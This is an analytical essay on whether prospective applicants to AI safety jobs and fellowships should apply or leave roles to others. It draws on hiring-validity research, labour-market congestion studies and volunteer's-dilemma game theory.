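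The argument holds even if candidates sometimes accept jobs they should decline, as long as they decline often enough. In the example with a possible gain of 1 and a possible loss of 3, suppose the candidate always accepts when that is right. Applying then does good on average only if they also decline in more than two-thirds of the cases where they should. If the possible loss were 1.5, they would need to decline in more than one-third. Someone who expects to accept any offer should decide before applying whether accepting would be good on average.

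In the strongest version of the replaceability argument, financially secure candidates are the ones who should hold back. They can turn down a salary more easily than most, but status and the prospect of enjoyable work may still tempt them to accept an offer. They can reduce that risk by writing down, before they apply, what they would have to learn about the runner-up to decline, and showing it to a friend.

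### Who judges fit better?

Letting the employer judge makes sense only if the employer judges better than the candidate does. One way to compare their judgment is by selection validity, the correlation between candidates' scores in a hiring process and their later job performance. A correlation of 0 means the scores don't predict performance at all, and 1 means they predict it perfectly.

In *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2021) reassessed decades of research on how well hiring tests predict job performance. Employers can observe the performance only of people they hired, who may differ less from one another than applicants do. This can make a test look less useful than it is, so earlier reviewers adjusted the correlations between test scores and performance upwards. Sackett and colleagues argued that these adjustments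 were too large. About 80% of the studies tested people who already had the job, and employers had usually chosen them by some other method, so the distortion was small.

Their revised estimate is 0.42, down from 0.51, for structured interviews, in which every candidate answers comparable questions and interviewers score the answers consistently. It is 0.33, down from 0.54, for work samples, which resemble the work tests common in AI safety hiring, and only 0.19 for unstructured interviews.

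Zell and Krizan (2014), in *Do People Have Insight Into Their Abilities?*, combined 22 reviews, covering thousands of studies, that compared people's opinions of their own abilities with test results, grades or supervisors' ratings. The average correlation was 0.29 overall, 0.26 for skills used at work, 0.20 for highly complex tasks and 0.32 for simple ones. Other research has found similar results. *The capability to align estimated performance with actual performance*, another meta-analysis, found a correlation of 0.32, and *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* found a moderate link between how intelligent people think they are and how they score on tests.

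It is tempting to set 0.42 beside 0.29 and declare the employer the better judge. But Sackett and colleagues corrected their figures for errors in measuring job performance, while most of those that Zell and Krizan averaged were uncorrected. A fairer comparison sets raw figures against raw figures and corrected against corrected:

| Method | Raw correlation | Corrected correlation |
|---|---|---|
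| Structured interviews | 0.28 and 0.36 (two reviews) | 0.42 |
| Work samples | 0.26 | 0.33 |
| Unstructured interviews | 0.13 and 0.21 (two reviews) | 0.19 |
| Self-assessment (ten reviews giving both figures) | 0.27 | 0.35 |

The corrections aren't identical, so small differences in the last column mean little. Still, a good interview is only somewhat better than self-assessment, and a single work sample may be no better. An informal chat is worse. Interviews also vary a lot in quality. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives a range of 0.18 to 0.66 for the middle 80% of estimates for structured interviews.

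Employers do better when they combine methods. Sackett and colleagues calculated an average validity of 0.47 across different combinations of up to five common methods, and 0.61 for six together. The six include tests of integrity and general cognitive ability, which AI safety employers don't usually list among their hiring stages, so 0.61 is better read as the figure for a very good process than as an estimate for any particular organisation. An employer that uses a work test, several structured interviews and a paid trial can reasonably hope for a validity well above 0.42.

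A candidate thinking about replaceability also has a harder task than most people in the self-assessment studies, because they have to compare themselves with rivals they have never met. The employer sees all the applicants and can give them the same test. Even when there are no rivals to consider, other people sometimes predict a person's performance more accurately than that person does, according to *Flawed Self-Assessment*, a 2004 review.

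None of this means hesitant candidates are usually better than they think. A correlation measures whether people who rate themselves higher tend to perform better, and it would be the same if everyone overrated themselves by an equal amount. *Flawed Self-Assessment* concludes that people do overrate themselves. Candidates who hold back out of modesty may be an exception, but the evidence for that in AI safety is mostly anecdotal.

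### How good is the person who gets the job?

The value of choosing among several applicants depends on how many there are and how well the employer can tell them apart. If scores and performance both follow a normal distribution, and the employer hires whoever scores highest, then

expected quality of the hire = validity × m(n)

Quality means job performance, measured in standard deviations above the average applicant. About one person in six is more than one standard deviation above average. The term m(n) is the expected value of the highest of n random draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The best of two scores is on average 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of ten is 1.54. Scores reflect performance imperfectly, so the top scorer's expected performance is lower than their score. Multiplying by the validity adjusts for this.

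| Number of applicants | m(n) | Expected quality, validity 0.42 | Expected quality, validity 0.61 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.24 | 0.34 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.65 | 0.94 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.05 | 1.53 |

An employer choosing at random would get an average of 0 however many people applied.

A candidate who applies for a job along with nine others, with no idea how they compare, should expect to be average. If a structured interview then ranks them first, they should expect to be 0.65 standard deviations above average. This estimate already allows for luck, since the top score is typically 1.54 standard deviations above average and the estimate counts less than half of that. A candidate who dismisses the whole result as a fluke is in effect assuming that the interview has no validity.

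The offer is much weaker evidence that the candidate is better than the runner-up. The second-highest of ten scores averages 1.00, so the runner-up's expected performance is 0.42, only about 0.23 below the candidate's. The chance that the candidate is actually better is about 57% with a validity of 0.42 and a little over 60% with a validity of 0.61. Someone who applies hoping the employer will identify the better of the two may be disappointed, unless their scores are far apart.

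The gap also gives the value of one more application. Adding a tenth applicant of unknown quality to a pool of nine raises the expected quality of the hire by only about 0.02, because nine times out of ten the employer hires someone else. When the employer hires the tenth applicant, the quality of the hire rises by the full 0.23 on average.

Candidates who doubt their own ability can estimate roughly how much those doubts should count against an offer. If self-assessments correlate with job performance at 0.35, interviews correlate with it at 0.42, and the errors in the two are unrelated, then someone who rates themselves one standard deviation below the average applicant but comes first out of ten in the interview should still expect to perform about 0.3 standard deviations above average. Their expected performance would fall to the average only if their self-rating were about two standard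 deviations below average, as it is for the two or three least confident applicants in every hundred.

The same assumptions allow a test of self-screening. Suppose five of the ten possible applicants stay away:

| Who applies | Expected quality, validity 0.42 | Expected quality, validity 0.61 |
|---|---|---|
| All ten | 0.65 | 0.94 |
| The five who rate themselves highest | about 0.71 | about 0.92 |
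| Five at random | 0.49 | 0.71 |

Self-screening can slightly improve hiring when the employer relies on one interview, because candidates' opinions of their own ability contain some information that the interview misses. With a better hiring process, the benefit disappears. The calculation may also overstate the benefit, because confident people may do well in interviews whatever their ability, and self-screening and interviews would then share some errors.

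Holding back because someone else would fill the job probably has effects closer to those in the last row. People who do this may have savings, take a particular view of ethics or worry more than most people about displacing others. None of these has much to do with being bad at the job. If they are about as able as the people who apply, the employer has fewer good candidates to choose from.

### What the employer cannot see

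The employer's judgement covers only part of the decision. A hiring process measures how much better the candidate would do the job than the runner-up. It isn't designed to estimate what either person would do without the job, and an employer trying to build a good team has little reason to find out.

Candidates know far better than the employer whether they have another offer, how long their savings will last and whether they would continue the work unpaid. They may also know about a weakness that a two-hour test won't reveal, such as losing interest in every project after a few months. A commenter on *Don't think, just apply! (usually)* thought self-screening was most useful when someone has strong information of this kind, particularly a reason they could almost certainly never accept the job. The employer can't discover that reason from a CV or a work test. If the employer pays for the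 tests and keeps encouraging them, candidates may have little incentive to withdraw later.

The candidate doesn't know the runner-up's alternatives, however, or, before applying, who the runner-up is. Private knowledge therefore justifies not applying mainly when it would lead the candidate to decline the job whoever the runner-up was. One way to check is to imagine being offered a role that the employer would otherwise leave empty. That is usually the strongest case for accepting, because nobody else loses the job. A candidate who would still decline, perhaps because their present work is more valuable, has no reason to apply except for practice or contacts. A candidate who would accept in that case, but not if there were a strong runner-up, can apply to find out which situation they face.

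## When does one more application do harm?

An application can lead an employer to mistakenly choose the applicant over a better one. It also takes time to write and read, whether or not someone else would fill the role. A candidate who holds back because "someone better will apply" may have any of these harms in mind, but they are reasons for different decisions.

### Hiring the weaker candidate by mistake

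The estimates in the previous section assumed that all applicants come from the same pool. In that case, an extra application can only raise the expected quality of the hire. But if the new applicant comes from a weaker group and the employer ignores this, the application can lower that expected quality.

Suppose an employer has one applicant, and people with that applicant's background perform at 1 on average. Someone else is thinking of applying, and people with their background average 0. Performance within each group has a variance of 1, so the weaker candidate has about a 24% chance of being the better of the two. The employer gives both a test, and each score is the candidate's true performance plus a random error with a variance of 3. If only the stronger candidate applies, the expected quality of the hire is 1. The table shows what happens when the weaker one applies too:

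| Variance of the error | How the employer decides | Chance of hiring the weaker candidate | Change in the expected quality of the hire |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Takes the higher score | 36% | −0.10 |
| 3 | Allows for background | 8% | +0.03 |
| 1 | Takes the higher score | 31% | +0.04 |
| 1 | Allows for background | 16% | +0.08 |

The employer expected the stronger candidate to score 1 point higher. If the weaker candidate instead scores 2 points higher, the result differs from that expectation by 3 points. When the error has a variance of 3, only a quarter of that difference, or 0.75 of a point, is real. That isn't enough to cancel the original gap of 1, so the employer should still hire the stronger candidate. The weaker candidate is the better choice only if they lead by more than 3 points. An employer who simply hires the higher scorer also picks the weaker candidate when they lead by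 between 0 and 3 points, which happens in nearly four-fifths of the cases in which they come first.

When the error has a variance of 1, half of the surprise reflects real ability, and a lead of more than 1 point is enough. An employer who ignores background still makes some mistakes, but they are now outweighed by the cases in which the candidate with the weaker background is better. The extra application goes from harmful to beneficial when the error variance falls below about 1.45. An employer who allows for background can't lose on average, because they can always disregard the extra application.

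Selection in AI safety may be at the noisy end of this range. *MATS fellow selection* (2026) analyses five cohorts of applicants to MATS, an AI safety research fellowship, and concludes that information from applications explains at most about 25% of the variation in mentors' later ratings of fellows. An error variance of 3 gives the same figure. The estimates for individual cohorts were 8%, 34% and 26%. Scores on a standard coding test helped predict who got in, but in three cohorts they were almost unrelated to the mentors' ratings. As in the hiring studies, these figures cover only people who got in, so they probably understate how informative applications are.

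An extra application does harm in this way only if the candidate is clearly weaker than the competition, the employer doesn't account for this, and the test is noisy. With an error variance of 3, the gap between the groups has to exceed about two-thirds of a standard deviation. If the groups have the same average, the extra application raises the expected quality of the hire by 0.28, nearly three times the largest loss in the table. Someone who doesn't know whether they are as good as the other applicant or a full standard deviation worse should therefore apply, unless they think the chance of being worse is above about 74%.

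### How screening affects who applies

*The Gatekeeper Effect* (Koren, 2023) shows why more people who doubt their fit apply when an employer adds a screening stage before a demanding test. In Koren's model, each candidate is either a good or a poor fit and has some private evidence about which. The screener also has evidence, and lets through only the candidates it rates as a good fit. Only these candidates prepare for and take the test. Every good fit who takes the test passes, and so do some poor fits.

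Screening stops most candidates who would fail from reaching the test, so applying wastes less of their time and people with weaker evidence of fit find it worthwhile. If the screener is right with probability q, the minimum odds of being a good fit at which a candidate will apply are multiplied by (1 − q)/q. Someone who would need a 50% chance of being a good fit before applying for an unscreened test will apply at 25% if the screener is right 75% of the time, and at 10% if the screener is right 90% of the time. Koren proves that the average self-assessed quality of applicants falls as the screener becomes more accurate.

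The employer can still benefit. A sufficiently accurate screener always makes a correct decision more likely. A poor one makes it less likely if suitable applicants outnumber the unsuitable applicants who would have passed the test, because the screener then turns away more suitable people than unsuitable ones. If those unsuitable applicants are more numerous, even a screener only slightly better than chance helps.

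Candidates who follow the advice to apply and let the employer judge are behaving like those in Koren's model. The advice works well when the first stage of screening is accurate, and less well when staff skim hundreds of CVs. Koren also finds that when two candidates compete for a job and the screener judges one of them less accurately, that candidate is more reluctant to apply. People moving into AI safety from other professions may be in that position. *New talent is coming to AI safety*, a forum article based on interviews with career changers and people who hire in the field, reports that three organisations had difficulty assessing credentials from other fields. Some good candidates may therefore hold back because they expect the employer to misjudge them. Koren's results are theoretical, and nobody appears to have tested them on AI safety applicants.

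### The employer's limited attention

Congestion occurs when an employer receives more applications than it can assess properly. According to *New talent is coming to AI safety*, reports of how long employers spend on a candidate range from 30 seconds for a CV to about five minutes. At those rates, 500 applications would take between about four and 42 hours. One more application adds a few minutes at most, but if many arrive, staff have to read each one less carefully or leave some unread.

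An additional application does harm here only if it takes attention away from a more promising one. Suppose an employer has time to read 100 of its 500 applications and chooses them at random. A new application has about a one in five chance of being read, and if it is, it takes the place of an average one. Someone more promising than the average applicant therefore improves the selection by applying, even if several others are better still. This standard is much easier to meet than being the best person for the job, particularly when many of the other applications are careless or automated.

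Applicants have little reason to consider the harm they do to others. Pivotal's *Should I apply to a 3.5% acceptance rate fellowship?* tells readers that applying slightly reduces everyone else's chance of a place but greatly increases their own. This is true, but if the number of places is fixed, the small reductions add up to exactly the applicant's gain.

Horton and Vasserman give a simple case in their presentation *Job-Seekers Send Too Many Applications*. Each applicant's quality is a random number between 0 and 1, so the best of A applicants has an expected quality of A/(A + 1). This is 0.900 with nine applicants and 0.909 with ten, so the tenth application adds 0.009. But if the person hired receives the whole value of the match, the tenth applicant has a 10% chance of getting 0.909. That gives an expected gain of 0.091, ten times what the application adds, and the other nine applicants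 lose the difference. For the hundredth applicant, the private gain is a hundred times the social gain.

Applicants also ignore how employers benefit from having more choice, which would lead them to apply too little. We can't tell from theory alone which effect is larger. A candidate who cares only about how well the job is done has already corrected for part of this, since they would value the tenth application at 0.009. They still have to subtract the time it takes to write and read the application.

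### An experiment with fewer applications

*Reducing congestion in labor markets* (Horton, Vasserman and Watt, 2024) tested whether an online labour market could do without some of its applications. The experiment covered about 46,000 job posts over four months. For a random half, the platform hid each post from new applicants once it had 50 active applications or had been up for five days. Employers could reopen a post by pressing a button, but only about 7% did.

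The number of applicants per job fell by 11% on average, and by much more for the most popular jobs. Before the cap, about 10% of jobs attracted about 40% of all applications. The cap had no discernible effect on whether the employer hired someone, or on wages, hours worked or feedback after the job. People who applied to the capped jobs were about 17% more likely to be hired. Late applicants had mostly been taking jobs from earlier ones, without making employers noticeably better off.

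This is good evidence that a market can have too many applications, but it doesn't show that AI safety does. The jobs were remote tasks such as programming, graphic design and data entry, and applications most often arrived about half an hour after the post appeared. Many applicants could probably do such tasks well enough. In research, the difference between a good hire and an excellent one may be much larger, and feedback scores might not detect it. The cap also excluded people for applying late, so they didn't have to judge their own ability or guess who else would apply.

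*Managing congestion in matching markets*, by Arnosti, Johari and Kanoria, explains who suffers from congestion. In its model, applying and screening both take effort, and employers don't know which applicants have already accepted other jobs. The market ends up in one of two states. In a screening-limited market, applying takes little effort and there are enough jobs for most applicants. Employers waste effort screening people who are no longer available, and some give up on hiring. In an application-limited market, screening takes little effort, but applicants compete by sending many applications that nobody reads. Applicants lose most when there are too few jobs.

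AI safety has many more applicants than jobs, like the application-limited market, but careful screening in AI safety takes a lot of effort. In the model, limiting how many applications each person can send helps employers in a screening-limited market, and applicants in an application-limited market with too few jobs. It usually does the other side little harm. Charging for applications or lengthening the forms helps employers just as much but leaves applicants worse off, unless someone returns the money to them or the longer forms make screening easier. But the model treats each applicant as either compatible with a job or not, so it leaves out the differences in quality among compatible people that AI safety employers most want to discover.

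Making applications costly can also discourage the wrong people. *Evaluating the Efficacy of Application Costs for Managing Congestion* examines a large online labour market that began charging workers to apply. Workers then sent fewer applications, chose jobs that suited them better and put more effort into each application, and matching improved. But they also took fewer risks. They became more likely to apply for work requiring familiar skills, and less likely to apply to employers who were in other time zones or spoke another language. The equivalent in AI safety would be a lawyer or a public health official who decides not to apply for a governance job.

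A hard test may work better than a time-consuming form. *Selection Procedures in Competitive Admission* (Hancart, 2026) presents a theoretical model in which candidates know their own ability and choose between two employers. When places are limited, more able candidates prefer the harder test because those who pass it face less competition. This result depends on candidates judging their own ability correctly, which many can't do well.

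The people who don't normally apply aren't necessarily worse candidates, either. *Why Don't Jobseekers Search More* (2023) reports an experiment on a job platform in Pakistan. Everyone received text messages about suitable vacancies, but some people also received a call inviting them to apply, while the rest had to call the platform themselves. The additional applications led to interviews 5.9% of the time, compared with 6.3% for ordinary ones. The small effort of starting an application had apparently held many people back, and they were about as employable as those who applied without a call.

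### AI-written applications

Much of the research on congestion is older than the tools that now write applications. In 2025, LinkedIn reported a 45% increase in applications over a year (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025, *Signaling in the Age of AI*). By January 2026, the number of applicants per job had doubled since spring 2022, yet two-thirds of recruiters said qualified people had become harder to find (Munis, 2026, *‘It feels challenging to break through’*). The head of a company that sells hiring tests told Fortune (2026) that employers spend more time reviewing applications and learn less from each.

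Better evidence on that last point comes from Freelancer.com, where people bid for short jobs with a price and a written proposal. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) found that before AI writing tools became common, a proposal one standard deviation more tailored to the job helped a worker as much as asking for $26 less. Tailoring took effort, and it predicted whether the worker would complete the job. After the tools spread, tailoring no longer predicted completion, and employers gave it much less weight. The paper also simulated a market in which written proposals carry no information. In that simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often.

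Cui and colleagues studied what happened after the same platform introduced its own AI writing tool in April 2023. The correlation between tailoring and hearing back from an employer fell by 52%, while the correlation with a worker's reputation on the platform rose by 22%. Overall hiring, wages and the share of jobs completed showed no clear change. Employers seem to have compensated by relying on work history, which is harder to fake but puts newcomers at a disadvantage.

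In the two-candidate example, AI writing increases the error in the scores. If the error variance rises from 1 to 3, the weaker candidate's application changes from slightly helpful to harmful for an employer who ignores background. Employers can avoid that loss by giving more weight to background, but a capable person with an unusual CV then has to do much better than everyone else to be hired.

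Applicants may not gain much from these tools. *Labor Market Signals*, by Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues, reports an experiment with 137 students and recruiters from four multinational companies. Access to ChatGPT improved cover letters, especially those of weaker applicants, but did not make an interview more likely. It improved the standard passages but not the part about motivation, which recruiters cared about more. In a follow-up experiment, recruiters did no better than chance at identifying the letters written with its help. The students used a version from early 2024, and current models write much better, so applicants may benefit now.

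AI safety employers have the same problem. *New talent is coming to AI safety* reports more AI-generated applications, including CVs that match the advert too closely to be true. One recruiter met applicants who could not discuss the experience on their own CVs during a call. MATS now has a language model grade the first two stages of its application, so one more application takes little staff attention at those stages. According to *MATS fellow selection*, MATS reviewers also seem to mark down AI-written text, though they have no explicit policy on it.

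A person who sincerely wants the job and writes their own application adds very little to this problem. If they hold back to spare the employer, the automated applications will still arrive, and the share of serious candidates will fall.

### The applicant's time

The cost that applicants can measure best is their own time. An undergraduate who blogs as yeedrag recorded the hours spent on applications to AI safety fellowships:

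| Programme | Hours | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATS | 22 | No offer |
| Astra | 17.5 | Offer, accepted |
| SPAR | 9 | Offer |
| LASR | 4 | Withdrew before the final interview |
| ERA | 3.5 | Offer |

Thirteen of the 22 hours for MATS went on separate applications to individual research groups, which MATS calls streams. *My MATS 11.0 application experience* describes an application that won a place in 2026 and took 35 to 40 hours, including 20 to 25 writing answers for nine streams. Eight of the nine rejected the applicant, who now recommends applying to three to five and thinks about 24 hours in total would have been enough. *My experience applying to MATS 6.0* reports 31 tracked hours for an applicant to an earlier cohort who had an unusually large number of interviews.

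People spend most of this time after the employer has encouraged them to continue. The successful 2026 applicant needed two hours for the first form, and MATS said in January 2026 that most people finished it in one or two. The 20 applications a year that Aird suggests would take 40 hours at two hours each, but 440 hours, or about a quarter of a working year, at 22 hours each. This supports Aird's advice to save careful thought for the longer stages.

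Applying looks worse when you add up everyone's time. *New talent is coming to AI safety* gives a hypothetical example of 500 people each spending four hours applying for one job. The 499 who don't get it spend 1,996 of the 2,000 total hours. Even if 90% of the applications were AI-generated and took no real effort, the rest would still take 200 hours.

Some of those hours are useful, because comparing candidates helps the employer find a good one. But the benefit of each extra applicant falls quickly. If everyone comes from the same pool and the hiring process has a validity of 0.42, the figure for structured interviews, going from 10 to 50 genuine applicants raises the expected quality of the hire by about 0.3 standard deviations and takes 160 more hours. Raising quality by about the same amount again requires 500 applicants and another 1,800 hours. If the person hired stays for two years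 and works 3,600 hours, the first improvement must make them about 4% more productive to justify the time spent, and the second must make them 50% more productive. A 4% gain seems likely in research, but a 50% gain is doubtful. A process that rejects most people after a short form would take much less time.

*Stop Applying And Get To Work*, a forum post by someone who had spent about seven months mainly applying for AI safety jobs and fellowships, argues that many unsuccessful applicants are practising how to look competent when they could be doing something useful. It recommends that they choose a risk to reduce, find the people already working on it, and offer them specific help. The advice is for people who expect very powerful AI soon, have struggled to find a position, can motivate themselves and have enough money to live on.

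The last condition drew most of the objections. Commenters pointed out that people with children, debts or no family support can't work unpaid, and some had seen others feel pressured to leave jobs or degrees. One suggested spending perhaps 80% of one's time on projects and 20% on applications, but admitted the numbers were arbitrary. Another warned that newcomers to policy work can do damage if they lack the right knowledge and contacts. The post's author replied that the first steps can be small and safe, such as correcting mistakes on an organisation's website, and that anyone with a good chance of getting a position should still apply for it.

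The post also assumes that good voluntary work improves someone's chances of getting a paid job more than another round of applications would. One commenter, for example, had handed over an organisation to a volunteer who had been helping competently for a while. Voluntary work could plausibly lead to a job, since an employer can learn more from months of work than from a two-hour test. But readers are less likely to hear about people whose voluntary work didn't lead to a job.

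### Applying to fewer jobs or leaving a job to someone else

The best of these reasons for applying to fewer jobs is the time applications take, because applicants lose that time themselves and can estimate how much it will be. Congestion is a further reason not to send careless or insincere applications, or to apply when one is clearly less promising than the average applicant. The risk of a hiring mistake is a good reason only for someone who knows of a serious weakness that the employer would miss or ignore.

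These costs matter most when the candidate is unlikely to get the job, whereas replaceability matters most when they are likely to get it. The table assumes that an application takes four hours and that the employer would otherwise hire someone else:

| Chance of an offer | Hours of applying per expected offer | Expected number of people displaced per application, if the candidate would accept |
|---|---|---|
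| 1% | 400 | 0.01 |
| 5% | 80 | 0.05 |
| 20% | 20 | 0.20 |

Someone with a 1% chance of getting the job has good reason to spend the four hours on something else, but hardly needs to worry about displacing the runner-up. That worry is more serious for someone with a 20% chance, even though applying is a good use of their time. Saving time is therefore a reason to drop the least promising applications. Dropping the most promising ones would do more to avoid displacing others, but those are also the applications most likely to give the employer a better hire.

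The effect on employers is different too. If every candidate applies only for the half of their usual jobs that suit them best, each employer has fewer applications to read, but most of the good candidates still apply somewhere. If candidates instead leave jobs to other people, some of the strongest may not apply anywhere. Declining an offer doesn't recover the time already spent writing and reading the application.

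## What happens when many candidates reason the same way?

A candidate who holds back for someone better assumes that the better person will apply, but that person may be making the same assumption. The forum poster who hears the replaceability argument about once a week suspects that the next best candidate often isn't applying either. The post compares this to the bystander effect, in which people are less likely to help a stranger when others are nearby, because each expects someone else to do it.

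The author has heard the argument from people who, in the author's opinion, would have got the job, and sees no sign that weaker candidates make it more often. Adverts that stress hiring only the very best probably make the problem worse. The post advises employers to reread their adverts from the perspective of someone with impostor syndrome, who persistently feels less capable than they are. It also suggests telling candidates about the problem and encouraging them to apply regardless of how skilled they think they are.

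This is one person's impression, and the post doesn't report who took the jobs. But we can work out what would happen if the suspicion were right.

### A job as a volunteer's dilemma

*Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) describes a game in which everyone benefits if at least one person makes a sacrifice, so each hopes someone else will. In hiring, suppose N people could do a job. They can't talk to one another, and none has reason to think they are better or worse than the rest. If at least one of them applies, the employer fills the role, which each of the N people values at V. Anyone who applies loses c, whether or not others apply.

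A candidate who knew that someone else would apply could save c by staying away, while one who knew that nobody else would apply should apply as long as V is larger than c. Candidates don't know what the others will do, so if they all behave alike, the only stable outcome is for each to apply with a probability p that makes applying and staying away equally good. If one option were better, everyone would switch to it.

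A candidate who applies gets V − c for certain. A candidate who stays away gets V unless the other N − 1 people all stay away too, which happens with probability (1 − p)^(N − 1). The two options are equally good when

V − c = V × (1 − (1 − p)^(N − 1))

This simplifies to (1 − p)^(N − 1) = c/V, and therefore

p = 1 − (c/V)^(1/(N − 1))

If applying costs 1% of the value of filling the role, the results are:

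| Number of candidates | Chance that each applies | Chance that the best one stays away | Chance that nobody applies | Average number of applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99% | 1% | 0.01% | 2.0 |
| 5 | 68% | 32% | 0.3% | 3.4 |
| 10 | 40% | 60% | 0.6% | 4.0 |
| 100 | 5% | 95% | 1.0% | 4.5 |

With ten candidates, there is only about a 0.6% chance that nobody applies, but a 60% chance that the best candidate doesn't. The chance that nobody applies never exceeds c/V, however many candidates there are. *Modeling Helping Behavior in Emergency Evacuations Using Volunteer's Dilemma Game* (2020) gives the same limit for people deciding whether to stop and rescue someone injured.

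Usually, then, the employer makes a worse hire and may never notice. By the earlier estimates for a single structured interview, the person hired will be about 0.4 standard deviations above the average candidate, compared with 0.65 if all ten had applied.

That loss has to be weighed against the time saved. Suppose, as before, that the person hired works 3,600 hours, and that one standard deviation of performance is worth a quarter of that (an invented figure), or 900 hours. If applying takes 1% of the hours worked, each application takes 36 hours, which is near the top of the range for the fellowship applications described earlier. The six people who don't apply save about 216 hours in total, and hiring someone weaker loses about the same amount. If applying takes four hours instead, each person applies about 53% of the time. Those who don't apply save about 19 hours in total, while the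 weaker hire loses about 140. So when applications are short, holding back loses far more than it saves.

### Is this free-riding?

In Diekmann's game, people volunteer too rarely because each ignores the benefit to everyone else. Altruistic candidates are in a different position. If V is the good that the role does for the world, it counts once, however many candidates care about it. The total good, after subtracting the cost of the applications, is

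V × (1 − (1 − p)^N) − N × c × p

The value of p derived above also maximises this. Candidates who couldn't coordinate, and who wanted only to fill the post and save time, would therefore be right to hold back as often as the formula recommends. But they are wrong to assume that any applicant will do. When the quality of the hire matters, a second or a tenth application has value even if someone else is certain to apply.

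The model also leaves out the main reason people give for holding back, which is to avoid displacing someone better. If that harm were counted as part of c, c would no longer be fixed, because a sole applicant displaces nobody. Real candidates don't know N, and they don't choose independently. If they have all read the same essays, they may all reach the same conclusion. An employer with weak applicants can also extend the deadline or approach people directly, which gives some of those who stayed away a second chance.

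Some people will apply whatever the others do, because they want the salary or would enjoy the work. If two of the ten are like this, the post will be filled, so in the simple game the other eight, who care only about preventing an empty post, should all stay away. The employer then has only two people to choose from, and the expected quality of the hire falls to 0.24.

### Whiff and Poof

Regan (1980), in *Utilitarianism and Co-operation*, showed that two people can each do the best thing available, given what the other does, and still fail as a pair. Whiff and Poof each have a button and can't influence each other's choice:

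| | Poof pushes | Poof doesn't push |
|---|---|---|
| Whiff pushes | 10 | 0 |
| Whiff doesn't push | 0 | 6 |

Suppose neither Whiff nor Poof pushes, and the result is 6. If either had pushed alone, the result would have been 0. So according to act utilitarianism, on which each person should choose the act with the best consequences, neither has done anything wrong. But if both had pushed, the result would have been 10. Two researchers could end up in the same position if each would leave a good job to found an organisation only when the other did too.

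An agreement to push helps only if it makes each person more likely to push, and act utilitarianism alone doesn't ensure that it will. A commenter suggested such an agreement under *Co-operative Utilitarianism* (2010), a blog post about Regan's book. The blogger replied that if both people agreed to push and then failed to, each would still have done the best thing given what the other did. Regan makes the same point. The philosopher Toby Ord suggested in another comment that the pair can have an obligation that neither member has alone. The blogger answered that only individuals, not sets of people, make decisions.

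*Doing Our “Best”?* (Hayward 2023) describes a similar trap in careers advice. Henry wants to improve the world and is considering political reform. An organisation called Doing the Best We Can points out that reform needs many people and is unlikely to succeed, so he would do more good by taking a well-paid job and donating. This seems correct until Henry notices that many talented friends have received the same advice. The organisation has helped to cause the shortage of campaigners by persuading each of them that too few people would join a campaign.

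Henry's problem resembles the first Whiff and Poof case, because reform becomes less promising as people drop out. Applying for a job usually works the other way round. The fewer people apply, the more one additional application is worth. Another of Regan's examples fits this better:

| | Poof pushes | Poof doesn't push |
|---|---|---|
| Whiff pushes | 3 | 4 |
| Whiff doesn't push | 4 | 0 |

If pushing the button means applying, this is a volunteer's dilemma in which filling the role adds 5 and each application subtracts 1. The best outcome is for exactly one candidate to apply, but the candidates can't tell from the situation which one should.

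This difference matters for advice. Henry's friends would have to change their plans together, because one person campaigning alone achieves little. But a candidate who learns that others are holding back has an immediate reason to apply, even if none of the others changes their mind. The more candidates believe that someone better will apply, the less likely it is to be true, but they don't notice because they can't see who else has stayed away.

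### What rule should everyone follow?

Regan suggests that if the two people in the second example are cooperative but can't communicate, they can look for something that distinguishes them. For example, if they faced the same choice yesterday and only Whiff pushed, they can repeat that. Without such a cue, they could both push and get 3, which is better than the 2.75 they would average by tossing coins. They can do better if each pushes with a probability of 4/5, for an average of 3.2. The volunteer's dilemma formula gives the same probability, since 1 − 1/5 = 4/5.

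But if Poof follows this rule, Whiff can expect 3.2 from either pushing or not pushing, so Whiff has no independent reason to follow it too. The rule makes sense only as one person's part in a shared plan. In Regan's own theory, people therefore first identify who else is willing and able to cooperate. They then do their part in the best plan for that group, treating the behaviour of everyone outside the group as fixed.

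One of Regan's larger examples comes close to a practical rule for candidates. Over a year, people have 1,000 opportunities to take a short cut across a lawn, and the ideal number of crossings is 100. The grass will be ruined if everyone crosses, but if nobody does, they lose 100 harmless short cuts. Each person could cross on a random tenth of occasions, but some have more to gain than others. Regan suggests that each person estimate the ideal number of crossings and the number of other people who would benefit more from crossing, then cross only if the second number is smaller.

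A candidate using this rule would estimate how many applications the employer could make good use of and how many potential applicants are more suitable. Expecting better people to apply is therefore not enough reason to hold back. If the employer could make good use of 40 applications and five potential applicants are more suitable, the candidate should apply.

The figures above give a rough idea of how many applicants are worth having. The tenth applicant improves the expected hire by about 0.02 standard deviations, or 20 hours of work, and spends four hours applying. The benefit falls to four hours at about the fortieth applicant. So if there are ten candidates, all of them should apply, and if there are 100, it would be better for about 60 to stay away. This ignores the employer's reading time and what rejected candidates do instead. Fewer applicants would be worth having if the application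 took longer, and more if the hiring process were more accurate.

The best people to stay away are those least likely to be good at the job. A shared rule could therefore set a threshold, so that people apply only if they rate their own fit above a certain level. The table compares four rules for ten candidates, assuming as before that self-ratings correlate with performance at 0.35 and that interviews make unrelated errors:

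| Rule that all ten follow | Average number of applicants | Chance that nobody applies | Expected quality of the hire, validity 0.42 | Expected quality of the hire, validity 0.61 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone applies | 10 | 0% | 0.65 | 0.94 |
| Apply if you rate yourself above average | 5 | 0.1% | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| Apply only if you rate yourself in the top tenth | 1 | 35% | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Toss a coin | 5 | 0.1% | 0.47 | 0.68 |

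The last two columns cover only the cases in which somebody applies. As in the earlier comparison, the above-average rule improves the hire only when the employer relies on one interview. With the better process, the hire is very slightly worse, but halving the number of applications saves enough time to roughly make up for it. A threshold also works better with a larger pool. With 100 candidates, the above-average rule comes out ahead even under the better process, by 1.56 to 1.53, because 50 applicants already give the employer plenty of choice.

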